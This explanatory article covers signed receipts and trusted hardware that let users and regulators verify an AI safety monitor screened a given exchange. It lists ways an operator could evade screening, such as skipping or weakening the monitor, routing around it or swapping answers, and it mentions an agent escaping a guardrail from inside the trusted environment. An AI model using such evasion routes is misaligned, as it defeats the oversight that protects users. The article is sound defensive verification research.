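# Signed receipts that let users verify an AI monitor screened their request

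## What a screening receipt is meant to show, and to whom

A screening receipt is a small signed record showing that a particular program, called the monitor, examined one request to an AI service and the service's response, and reached a verdict such as "allowed" or "blocked". The monitor is usually an AI classifier. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI service and usually the machines it runs on. Operators promise to screen requests, but users have no way to see this happen, and receipts are a proposed solution.

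Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A national health regulator has designated a monitor to look for dangerous dosing advice, and the company states on its website that this monitor screens all traffic. A user asks the chatbot how many painkiller tablets she can take in a day. She would like evidence that the monitor examined the reply before it reached her, but she has only the company's statement and the reply itself, which would look the same if no monitor existed.

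Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute probe inside the company's model, Claude, that "screens all traffic" and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A user cannot confirm from Claude's reply that the probe ran.

### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became a very public example of the problem in January 2026. Anyone could ask its account on the social network X to alter a photograph. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images that just over three million were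 sexualised, including images of men and children.

On 14 January X's safety team announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot over the following two weeks. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to their report, which the Irish Examiner carried as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X and xAI did not tell the reporters what, if anything, had changed between the rounds.

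This does not make the announcement false, because it concerned Grok's account and its use within X. Conger and colleagues noted that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. But outsiders could only find out where the safeguards applied by trying individual prompts, and the reporters learned little even from a failed prompt, since Grok sometimes returned a generic error or nothing at all.

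*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), which proposes recording AI refusals in public logs, cites the incident as its motivation. Kamimura writes that the provider claimed its moderation was working while the images were being generated. Press accounts confirm that there were millions of images, but the company statements they quote were made afterward. Kamimura's complaint that no outsider could verify whether the claimed safeguards were in force holds regardless of when the company made its claims.

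### The parties and their interests

In the medicines case, the user has the text of both her request and the reply, but she knows nothing about the machines in between. The operator controls those machines and the network, sees all the traffic, and has reasons to screen less than it advertises, because a monitor uses computing power, delays answers, and sometimes blocks harmless ones. An honest operator also has an interest in receipts, since without them users have no more reason to believe its promise than a dishonest competitor's.

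The monitor is software that can examine only what reaches it. The regulator that designated it wants the version it approved, and no other, to screen every exchange, but does not see the traffic. An auditor, acting for the regulator or for a user with a complaint, arrives weeks or months later and needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. The hardware vendor, a company such as Intel or AMD, vouches only that a genuine chip it made produced a given statement.

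*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar set of parties for a public agency that scores grant proposals with AI. Someone has to keep the list of approved software versions, and Bicakci prefers an independent custodian because the agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list itself. The same concern applies to a monitor, and the designating body is the obvious candidate to keep its list.

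### How the promise can fail

An operator could break the promise most easily by running no monitor at all. An operator who expects some inspection might instead run a modified monitor with the same name but a more lenient threshold. It might screen only some of the traffic, leaving the monitor on for accounts that look like inspectors' and turning it off at busy hours. Or it could swap the answer after screening, so that the monitor allows a reply recommending at most eight tablets but the user receives a different text.

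A provider can leave some of its traffic unscreened without meaning to. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a software flag intended for internal use only caused the gap, which covered some 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

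### Hashes, signatures and attested hardware

A user can detect a swapped answer with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "eight tablets" to "eighty tablets" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. If the monitor records the hash of the answer it examined, the user can compute the hash of the answer on her screen and compare the two.

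A bare hash in a file proves little, because the operator could have put it there. A *digital signature* settles where it came from. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature on a piece of data, anyone with the public key can check it, and the check fails if a single character of the data has changed. Write x for the request, y for the response, v for the verdict and H for the hash function. The core of a receipt is then

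(v, H(x), H(y)), with a signature over all three.

Whether a receipt can be trusted depends on who holds the private key, because an operator who can read the key can sign verdicts on exchanges that no monitor screened. The usual remedy is to run the monitor inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a region of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's owner. The monitor generates its key there, and the key never leaves. The aim is that the operator of the medicines chatbot cannot inspect or alter the monitor, even though they own the computer. Hardware attacks limit this isolation.

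The user also needs to know that the program in the TEE is the one the regulator approved. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a *measurement*. The regulator publishes the measurement of the approved monitor. If the operator edits the code to block less, the measurement changes.

An *attestation* reports that measurement to outsiders in a statement signed with a hardware or cloud vendor's key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that without attestation a dishonest host could run the program unprotected while claiming to protect it, modify it before loading, or present a different program as the real one. To get an attestation, the user's software sends a *nonce*, a freshly chosen random value, and receives a reply containing the nonce and the measurement, signed with the vendor's key. *Double Blind Evals* (2026),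 which applies TEEs to safety audits, describes how the user's software checks this reply. The software traces the signature back to the vendor, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, so that an old reply can't be reused, and compares the measurement with the expected one. An attestation can also include data chosen by the program, so the monitor can add its public key, which ties the signatures on receipts to the approved code.

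### Why attestation alone is not enough

Suppose the operator loads the genuine monitor on Monday and the regulator's checks all pass. On Tuesday the operator sends users' questions straight to the chatbot, bypassing the monitor. A fresh attestation still correctly passes, because the approved program is running, even though it receives no questions. The attestation shows the user with the painkiller question that a genuine monitor is running in the operator's data centre, but not whether it screened her exchange.

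*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It justifies receipts on the grounds that platform attestation and ordinary logs are "both necessary but insufficient" as proof of what happened in a single inference, meaning one run of a model on one input. Attestation describes a program and its surroundings, typically at one moment, which in practice is often when the program started.

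A program can also change after the hardware has measured it. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of a TEE that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the signed hash has gone out. A matching measurement is therefore reassuring only if someone competent has read the code behind it and found no way to do this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for using TEEs to run the routers that relay AI requests, treats closing the gap between check and use as a separate property from attested release and the provenance of the response, and each of the three needs its own proof.

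### Why the operator's log is not enough

If a user doubts that her request was screened, the operator could show her its log, with her question, the time and the word "allowed". But Chueayen (2026) points out in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* that the party whose decision is questioned is often the one that made the record. The operator can write "allowed" beside an exchange that no monitor examined, or make up the whole log just before an audit. Signing the log with the operator's own key prevents outsiders from tampering with it, but the operator can still sign false entries.

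Logs can also fail when the operator is honest. In the Anthropic case, The Next Web reports, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so anyone looking for the flagged exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. An auditor who relied on the log would have found nothing wrong.

Regulators already hedge against this in other fields. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, receives quarterly figures from X on how quickly it reviews reports of hate and terror content, and Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* states that it will check them against its own tests. (Its investigation of X over the Grok images was still undecided in October 2026.)

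Like a log entry, a receipt concerns one exchange, and like an attestation, it rests on a key that the operator should not be able to use. Three published formats each supply part of this. Tsyrulnikov's receipt records an inference by a model in a TEE. Chueayen's records the issuer's own decision to allow or block a request, and requires no TEE. Kamimura's records that a system received a request and then refused it, answered it or failed. None of the three is designed mainly to record the verdict of a monitor named by an outside body. All three are unfinished drafts, and Kamimura knows of no one else who has implemented the third.

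### Three claims to keep apart

With a valid receipt for her painkiller question, the user can conclude that *the monitor ran on this exchange*, meaning that the approved program examined this question and this answer and returned the verdict "allowed". This conclusion assumes that the hardware is sound, that the key belongs to the approved program, and that the program hashes the data it actually processed. Tsyrulnikov adds that a receipt covers only what the signing program observed, so it leaves out anything the operator does that the program can't observe.

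Valid receipts, however many, cannot establish the much larger claim that *the monitor ran on all exchanges*, because other requests may have received none. Tsyrulnikov's format includes a sequence number, but an unbroken sequence does not prove that the operator handed over every receipt. Kamimura concedes that running the logging program in a TEE does not solve the problem either, because the program cannot log a request that never reaches it.

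According to Chueayen, comparison with a record that the issuer did not produce would expose an omission. Users have such a record, since each knows what she asked and what she received. A user who finds no receipt for her exchange has found an omission. To estimate coverage, the share of all requests that the monitor screened, somebody has to collect many such checks from every channel. If Anthropic had issued receipts to its public users during those eleven months, those users could have received a valid receipt for every exchange while the contractors' traffic went unscreened.

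A signature cannot show that the verdict was right. Classifiers often make mistakes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a developer ran a stated safety filter. One such filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples when the paper measured it. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant scoring, where attestation can show that the declared model processed the unaltered proposal but not that the score was fair. The policy behind a verdict may also be at fault. If X had run a monitor whose rules permitted putting strangers in bikinis, Grok could have released millions of these images, each with a valid receipt marked "allowed".

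## Placing the monitor so that answers cannot bypass it

A receipt can show that the monitor examined an exchange without showing that the monitor could have stopped it. The monitor's ability to stop an answer depends on where the operator installs it. The operator can put it inside a program that carries all the traffic and sends each answer to the user, or leave the existing system as it is and consult the monitor separately. Both arrangements can produce the same signed record. But if the verdict on the painkiller answer had been "blocked", the program in the first arrangement could have withheld the answer, while the existing system in the second could still have sent it.

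### A monitor in the path

In the first arrangement, a program called a wrapper runs in a TEE with the monitor. The user's software checks the wrapper's attestation and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the operator's other machines carry only ciphertext. The wrapper decrypts the question and passes it to the chatbot, which may run elsewhere. When the draft answer comes back, the monitor examines it together with the question. If the verdict is "allowed", the wrapper signs a receipt and sends it to the user with the answer. If the verdict is "blocked", the wrapper discards the draft and sends a refusal.

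Anyone who reads the wrapper's code can confirm that it never sends out a blocked draft. If the measurement matches that code, the receipt supports the claim that the monitor screened the answer and that the wrapper released it only after the monitor allowed it.

This holds only for answers that go through the wrapper. *ACLE-MCP* (2026), a design for controlling how AI models use remote tools, allows its checkpoint to be, for example, a proxy server in front of the protected program or a companion process beside it, but only if the provider closes every path around the checkpoint. An operator who trained the chatbot can always run a second copy without the wrapper. The user's software can protect her by sending her question only to a wrapper it has verified.

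The wrapper must also keep control of the answer after the monitor has examined it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) sets a stricter rule for API routers, the services through which customers reach several companies' models. The component that sees the decrypted text must also build the request to the model, since otherwise the operator could change the request on the way. Screening requires less control. If the operator changes the draft before the monitor sees it, the monitor still examines the text that the user will receive, but a change made afterwards would defeat the screening.

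### What attested routers cost

Attested API routers show the trade-offs of putting a verified program in the path of every request, although they do not screen anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* considers how much of a router belongs in the TEE. If the whole router runs inside, the measurement covers a large, frequently changing program that no user can check against its source code. If only a side component runs inside, the operator's ordinary server still terminates the user's connection and can read and rewrite everything. The paper's design, AEGIS, puts three jobs in the TEE: terminating the connection, relaying the text unchanged, and holding the list of permitted destinations.

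The trusted part has 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236 lines for it and 10,434 for the nearest comparable open-source gateway. To test whether anyone could realistically audit a program this size, the AEGIS team planted ten violations of its security rules and gave the code to two AI coding agents. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. A wrapper with a monitor would be harder to audit, because the classifier adds billions of numerical weights that nobody can check by reading.

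AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary process added 3.7, so the TEE and the client-side check account for about 2 milliseconds. Opening a verified session added a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds. Large requests were delayed more, by a median of 183 milliseconds at four megabytes, because the relay has to encrypt every byte and carry it across the boundary.

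Wang and Tian report a smaller figure, 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, but they measured it on a single Apple computer without a TEE. They also ran 30 live requests through Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves, where checking the attestation took 4.8 milliseconds per session. The live requests each took more than three seconds, so a user would not notice either router's delay.

The two designs give the user different evidence. AEGIS attests the session. The user's software verifies the TEE before it sends anything, and AEGIS produces no separate record of each request. Wang and Tian's router signs a closing record for every request, with commitments to the request and the complete response, the route taken and the expected charge. The operator can suppress that record, leaving the user with an answer she cannot confirm.

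Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it, which creates a timing problem for a monitor that a router can avoid. Wang and Tian's router forwards each piece immediately and signs at the end, which is good enough for checking a bill. If a wrapper screened answers this way, the user could read "eighty tablets" before the monitor had judged the answer. The wrapper therefore has to hold back the whole answer or run a classifier that checks the text as it is produced. In Wang and Tian's live tests, the first byte arrived after about 1.3 seconds and the request finished after about 3.3, so holding back the answer would have added about two seconds of waiting, plus the time the monitor needs.

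### A monitor at the side

In the second arrangement, the user's connection ends at the operator's ordinary server. The server gets an answer from the chatbot, sends a copy of the question and answer to a monitor running in a TEE, and receives a signed verdict. The operator's own software then controls what the user receives. An operator can add such a monitor without rebuilding its service, and the chatbot can keep running if the monitor crashes.

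If the user receives an "allowed" receipt whose hashes match her question and answer, she can draw the same conclusion about screening as she could if the monitor were in the path. But the receipt alone doesn't show whether the monitor examined the answer before she saw it, because the operator could send every answer immediately and consult the monitor only when somebody asks for a receipt.

A "blocked" receipt shows only that the monitor rejected the request, not that the request was stopped. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that checks the credentials of outside tool servers before an AI application connects to them. The same check runs in both of its modes, but a negative verdict prevents the connection in the stricter mode and produces a warning in the open mode. An auditor who saw only the signed verdict could not tell whether the connection went ahead.

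| What the user or auditor has | Monitor in the path | Monitor at the side |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and a matching "allowed" receipt | The monitor examined the exchange, and the wrapper released the answer afterwards | The monitor examined the exchange, possibly after the user had the answer |
| A "blocked" receipt | The monitor objected and the wrapper withheld the draft | The monitor objected, and the operator may have sent the answer anyway |
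| An answer with no valid receipt | The answer came by another route, or the receipt went missing | The operator never consulted the monitor, or kept the receipt |

The user's software could supply the missing enforcement by hiding each answer until it has a valid "allowed" receipt. This would work well for the woman asking about painkillers, since she wants the protection. It would not have helped with the Grok images, because the people who requested them would have had no reason to install software that hid them. Where screening protects somebody other than the user, the operator needs a monitor in the path, and somebody has to look for traffic that bypasses it.

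### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system of the first kind in March 2026. They call the monitor a guardrail, and they set out to let a developer prove that a public guardrail ran without revealing the private AI agent behind it. (An agent is a model that plans and uses tools as well as answering questions.)

The developer first loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, into a TEE, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input. The measurement therefore covers the guardrail but not the agent, so users can check the guardrail without seeing the agent. Inside the TEE, the wrapper runs a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. The agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through this server, where the guardrail examines them.

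For a request x and response r, the wrapper computes the commitment

d = Hash(x, r)

and asks the hardware for an attestation that contains both d and the measurement. The user checks the attestation against the published wrapper and recomputes d from the texts she has. The proof contains no separate verdict. Its reader infers from the public code that the response passed through the guardrail, so it is evidence of a guardrail run and not yet a receipt of the kind described earlier.

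Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 and running in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Users of this set-up trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, tested on the ToxicChat dataset. The other was Loki, a tool that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by web search.

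The team then simulated a cheating developer. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, and verification failed in all 10 attempts because the measurement no longer matched. They also altered a random byte of the attestation 100 times and of the response 100 times, and verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures should produce this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the team implemented them correctly. The tests did not include attacks on the hardware or attempts by the agent to escape the guardrail from inside.

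An agent could in principle bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands there. The attestation would stay valid because the hardware takes its measurement before the agent arrives. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, with no executable code.

Running inside the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. Llama Guard took 547 milliseconds per check instead of 421, and Loki took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. The timings varied widely, so these percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the small ordinary instance that could otherwise have run the agent. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The larger machine was needed mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold all the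 guardrail software in memory. The ratio would be much smaller for a busy service that already rents large machines.

The team's Telegram demonstration bot gives weaker evidence than the design. Its attestations commit to the response but not the request. The reply "Yes, that is a safe amount" might be harmless after a question about two tablets and dangerous after a question about twenty, and a user who can check only the reply has no proof of which question the guardrail saw. The developer also owns the Telegram account and could post an unscreened message through it. The user would discover this only by asking for an attestation and checking it.

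### Which model gave the verdict

Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent each exchange over the internet to OpenRouter, a commercial API router, and acted on the reply. The attestation therefore covers the code that made the call, including the address and the name of the requested model, but not the model that produced the reply. If the hosting company had substituted a smaller or more lenient classifier, the attestation would have looked the same.

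Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave each verifier to decide whether to trust the external service. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but this doesn't reveal which weights OpenRouter's supplier has loaded. Wang and Tian cite audits that found third-party services making deceptive claims about their models, so the concern is realistic. A regulator that had approved a particular classifier could not use such a proof to confirm that its classifier gave the verdict.

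To close this gap, the operator has to run the classifier in attested hardware too. A small classifier may need only an ordinary processor (CPU). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in Intel's trusted execution environments, and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. It also found that CPUs can be cheaper or more secure than GPUs for running language models confidentially.

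When a protected virtual machine uses a GPU, the verifier needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which Intel's hardware attests the software in the virtual machine, NVIDIA's attests the GPU, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. The GPU releases the encryption keys only after its attestation passes verification.

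A program can load the model's weights after the hardware has measured it, so the weights need a separate check. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) hash the weights once per run and sign that hash together with the model's input, its output and the GPU's attestation. A regulator could publish the hash of the approved weights alongside the measurement of the approved program, and a substituted classifier's hash would then not match.

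Published measurements of how much GPU protection reduces performance vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a model close in size to Llama Guard 3-8B, on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Protection raised the time per request by 21% and cut total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) a second. They advise operators to start by planning for 15 to 25% extra capacity. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a performance loss of only 4 to 8% on the same type of chip.

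Results on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips vary just as much, but the cause is clearer. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a protected B300 calculated at 99.8% of normal speed, yet language models running on it lost 13 to 27% of their throughput. The loss came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. Protection adds a fixed delay to each transfer and makes transfers that normally overlap run one at a time. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the gap in their main test. Asad and Grunseid reduced the slowdown on a B200 to between 1 and 3% with careful configuration, while standard inference software lost 30 to 40%. Both teams work for vendors of confidential computing, which have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they published their poor results along with the good ones. Software also had a large effect on the H100. *Proof-of-Concept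 for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that a simple set-up ran 1.87 times slower under protection, and that tuning reduced the added latency to 1% for models above 30 billion parameters.

None of these benchmarks tested a safety classifier, which reads a whole exchange and writes only a few words. Asad and Grunseid list short outputs after long inputs among the workloads with high overhead, but they trace that overhead to encrypted traffic between several GPUs, and an eight-billion-parameter classifier fits on one. Yin and Wang report that a customer who rents several linked GPUs cannot yet verify the software that controls the links, and using a single GPU avoids this problem too.

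To prove screening, only the monitor needs to run in the TEE, and the much larger chatbot can stay on ordinary hardware. If the 21% slowdown applied to the 421 milliseconds that Llama Guard took outside the TEE, each answer would arrive about 90 milliseconds later. That delay seems acceptable for a chatbot whose answers take several seconds, and the extra engineering may deter operators more.

### Signing each decision

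KNOX (October 2026) comes closer to a signed verdict than Proof-of-Guardrail does, although it judges an agent's actions rather than a chatbot's answers. Duddu and colleagues designed it for regulators who want to observe an AI system before its release. A planning model reads the user's instruction and lists the tool calls needed to carry it out. A second model, the executor, does the work. Before each call, a monitor checks the proposed action against the list and a set of rules and returns ALLOW or BLOCK, and the tool runs only after ALLOW. All of these components run in an Intel TEE connected to a protected H100, and the monitor signs a statement covering the action, the rules it applied and the verdict.

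In one KNOX experiment, compromised tools issued forbidden system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or a network connection. The monitor blocked every attempt that passed through it, but a tool can also make system calls from within its own code, bypassing the monitor. Across 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented only 74% of the violations. Adding restrictions in the operating system brought this to 100%. The hardware attestation does not directly confirm that those restrictions are switched on, a weakness that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

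Producing the evidence took little time, about 4 milliseconds per run for the hardware attestation and 0.1 milliseconds for a signature. Jin and colleagues request a new hardware attestation for every response, so they incur the 98 milliseconds each time, while KNOX uses one attestation to certify a key that then signs many records. For the slowest rule, which uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure complies with privacy law, KNOX's record-keeping added 30 to 53 milliseconds to runs lasting between 29 and 231 seconds. Total overhead stayed below 1% in every test.

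That figure leaves out the overhead of the TEE. Duddu and colleagues put this at less than 7%, citing three earlier benchmarks, but one of those, the H100 study by Wang and colleagues, found that requests took 21 to 27% longer. An operator planning such a system should use the higher numbers until it has measured its own. Duddu and colleagues also say that KNOX could serve ordinary chatbots, with a judge model assessing each input and output, but all their experiments involve agents using simulated tools.

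### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

The verdict can still be wrong even if the operator has closed every other path and attested the classifier's weights. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe items in Jin and colleagues' test, and each of those misses could have carried a valid proof. Of the items it passed as safe, 13% were unsafe. That figure would be lower for a service with a smaller share of unsafe requests than the test set, where they made up somewhat more than a fifth. Of the items the classifier flagged, 41% were harmless.

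Loki did better at catching errors, finding 81% of the non-factual answers, but it also rejected 39% of the factual ones. The judge in KNOX, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B, blocked every unlawful disclosure attempted by two of the three executor models and 81.8% of those attempted by the third, Gemma-3-12B. It let through 90 to 96% of the lawful disclosures. KNOX's simpler rules, which compare a proposed action with an exact list, made no mistakes in the tests. Signatures look the same on a judge's opinion and an exact comparison, so anyone relying on a verdict needs to know which kind of check produced it.

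A guardrail can make errors by accident, and a developer who can read a public guardrail's code can also look for harmful answers that it will pass. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, since most users cannot judge a classifier themselves.

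With a designated monitor, the regulator can do this job. It can test the classifier on its own set of medicine questions, decide whether the error rates are acceptable, and publish the hash of the weights it tested. The user who asked about painkillers could then learn from her receipt that the same classifier had allowed her answer, and look up how often it misses a dangerous dose.

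## Writing the receipt: fields, hashes and verdict

If the signature covers only a verdict and two hashes, an operator could still cheat by getting the verdict from a more lenient classifier, or by giving the same receipt to every customer who asks the same question and receives the same answer. A practical receipt needs more fields to prevent this. In the medicines case, the wrapper might send the user the receipt below with her answer. The values are illustrative, and long ones are shortened to their first and last four characters.

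```
{
  "version":          1,
  "receipt_id":       "7c1e…a94b",
  "issued_at":        "2026-12-01T09:14:07Z",
  "nonce":            "e3b7…50d2",
  "request_hash":     "4f9a…c21e",
  "response_hash":    "b06d…77f3",
  "verdict":          "allowed",
  "monitor":          "dose-monitor 2.3",
  "monitor_hash":     "91c4…0ae8",
  "policy":           "dosing-rules 2026-11",
  "policy_hash":      "2d58…e6b1",
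  "measurement":      "a7f0…3c9d",
  "attestation_hash": "c83e…19b5",
  "signature":        "5be2…d04f"
}
```

The request hash covers `{"question":"How many painkiller tablets can I take in a day?"}`, and the response hash covers `{"answer":"You can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours."}`.

| Field | What it holds | The cheat it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | The format's version, which also fixes the signature algorithm | Getting a checker to accept a weaker algorithm |
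| `receipt_id` | A random value that no other receipt shares | Counting one receipt as evidence for two exchanges |
| `issued_at` | The time at which the monitor finished | Screening an answer only when an auditor asks about it |
| `nonce` | A random value chosen by the user's software | Sending an old receipt instead of screening again |
| `request_hash` | The hash of the question | Presenting a verdict on another question as a verdict on hers |
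| `response_hash` | The hash of the answer | Changing the answer after screening |
| `verdict` | The monitor's decision | Presenting a blocked exchange as an allowed one |
| `monitor`, `monitor_hash` | The classifier's name and the hash of its weights | Substituting a more lenient classifier |
| `policy`, `policy_hash` | The name of the rules and the hash of the file that contains them | Keeping the approved classifier but loosening its rules |
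| `measurement`, `attestation_hash` | The wrapper's measurement and the hash of the attestation that reports it | Running a modified wrapper |
| `signature` | A signature over all the other fields | Editing a field or making up a receipt |

The policy needs its own hash because many classifiers return a score, and the program around them blocks anything that scores above a threshold. An operator who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would block fewer dangerous answers without changing the weights. If the policy file contains both the threshold and the rules, changing either one changes the file's hash.

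The verdict should come from a short published list that includes a value for failed screening. If the classifier crashes and the wrapper is set to release answers anyway, a list with only "allowed" and "blocked" would force the wrapper to sign a false verdict or issue no receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a receipt format for the actions of AI agents, has an "error" status alongside "success" and "denied".

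### Three published formats

Three formats published in 2026 supply most of these fields, but none has all of them.

| | Attested Inference Receipt (Tsyrulnikov) | Enforcement Attestation Receipt (Chueayen) | AEX (Guan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the response | Yes | No | Yes, including streamed responses |
| Verdict | No | Yes, on the request only | No |
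| Evidence about the model | Hash of its weights | Its name | None |
| TEE | Yes | Not required | Optional |
| Nonce | Optional | No | Optional |
| Encoding | Binary | JSON | JSON |

The Attested Inference Receipt, or AIR, comes closest to the example. Tsyrulnikov lists 16 required fields and two optional ones, including both hashes, the hash of the model's weights, the measurement and a hash of the attestation document. A receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The draft describes it as evidence and "not an appraisal verdict", but that phrase refers to the hardware attestation, which somebody still has to check. The format has no field for a decision about the content of an exchange, and a developer cannot add one because checking software must reject any receipt with an unknown field. This rule stops an operator from adding fields that some programs ignore and others act on.

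A monitor could use AIR for screening without any change to the format. Because the monitor is a model, it could issue an AIR receipt for its own run, with the question and answer together as the input and a verdict such as "allowed" as the output. The user would hash the exchange, then hash each possible verdict to find which one matches. The model hash would identify the monitor instead of the chatbot. However, AIR covers only the processor's attestation, so if the monitor runs on a GPU, the evidence about the GPU has to be sent separately.

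Chueayen's format records a decision as ALLOWED, BLOCKED or SUPPRESSED. ALLOWED means that the issuer let the request go on to the model provider, a decision made before any answer exists. The painkiller question would rightly receive ALLOWED because it is harmless, whatever the chatbot then replied. Other details suggest that the format is meant more for controlling costs than for screening content. SUPPRESSED is for requests stuck in a loop, one required field holds an estimate of the euros saved, and the sample receipt applies a policy called "budget_guard".

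*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension for the APIs through which software uses language models. Guan is concerned about unofficial resellers that alter requests or answers in transit. AEX adds a single signed field, which existing applications can ignore, to the ordinary response. The field ties the request to the response and is signed by whichever company issued it. It contains no verdict and no evidence about which model ran, but AEX covers streamed and edited answers in more detail than the other two formats.

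AIR and Chueayen's format are Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals, not standards. The IETF states that anyone can write an Internet-Draft and that these drafts "have no formal status". They expire after six months, on 6 January 2027 for AIR and 9 February 2027 for Chueayen's. AEX is a research paper with a prototype, which Guan tested against a simulated model on one computer.

Unlike these three, *Notarized Agents* combines an input hash, an output hash and a result in its receipts. But the service that carries out an agent's action signs the receipt, and "denied" means that the service itself refused. An operator that copied this arrangement would be vouching for its own screening. A screening receipt needs the same fields, signed by the monitor.

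Where these formats hash both texts, they do so separately, whereas Jin and colleagues include a single hash of the combined texts in their proof of a guardrail run. Separate hashes let an auditor who has only a saved copy of the answer confirm that the monitor examined it, but they also make a short text easier to guess from its hash.

### Why the same content can have different hashes

A hash depends on bytes, and software can write the same content in many different ways. Most web services exchange data as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The painkiller question might leave the user's phone as the first line below and reach the monitor as the second, after a server in between has read and rewritten it. ("Temperature" is a setting for how random the model's answers are.)

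```
{"question":"How many painkiller tablets can I take in a day?","temperature":1.0}
{ "temperature": 1, "question": "How many painkiller tablets can I take in a day?" }
```

Both lines contain the same data, but they differ in order, spacing and how the number is written. Their hashes would not match, so the user's software would wrongly report tampering.

The usual remedy is to convert the data to one agreed form before hashing it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out rules for this, and AEX uses them. The software removes spaces between elements and sorts the names, including those inside nested objects. It leaves lists in their original order, which matters for a conversation. Each number takes a single form, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Characters written as codes, such as `\u20ac` for the euro sign, become the characters themselves,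 apart from a few that JSON cannot contain directly. Finally, the software encodes the result as UTF-8, the standard way of turning text into bytes. Both lines above then become

```
{"question":"How many painkiller tablets can I take in a day?","temperature":1}
```

and have the same hash.

These rules don't remove every difference. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, allows "é" to be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on a screen, but JCS deliberately doesn't convert one to the other. If a French user asks about "paracétamol" and a server changes the form of the "é", the hashes won't match. Dates can cause the same problem. Rundgren and colleagues show that some programs read a time ending in "10Z" and write it back as "10.000Z". Software between the user and the monitor therefore has to pass text on unchanged.

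Large numbers can cause different data to have the same hash. JCS stores numbers with about 16 digits of precision, so two 17-digit customer numbers may round to the same value. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

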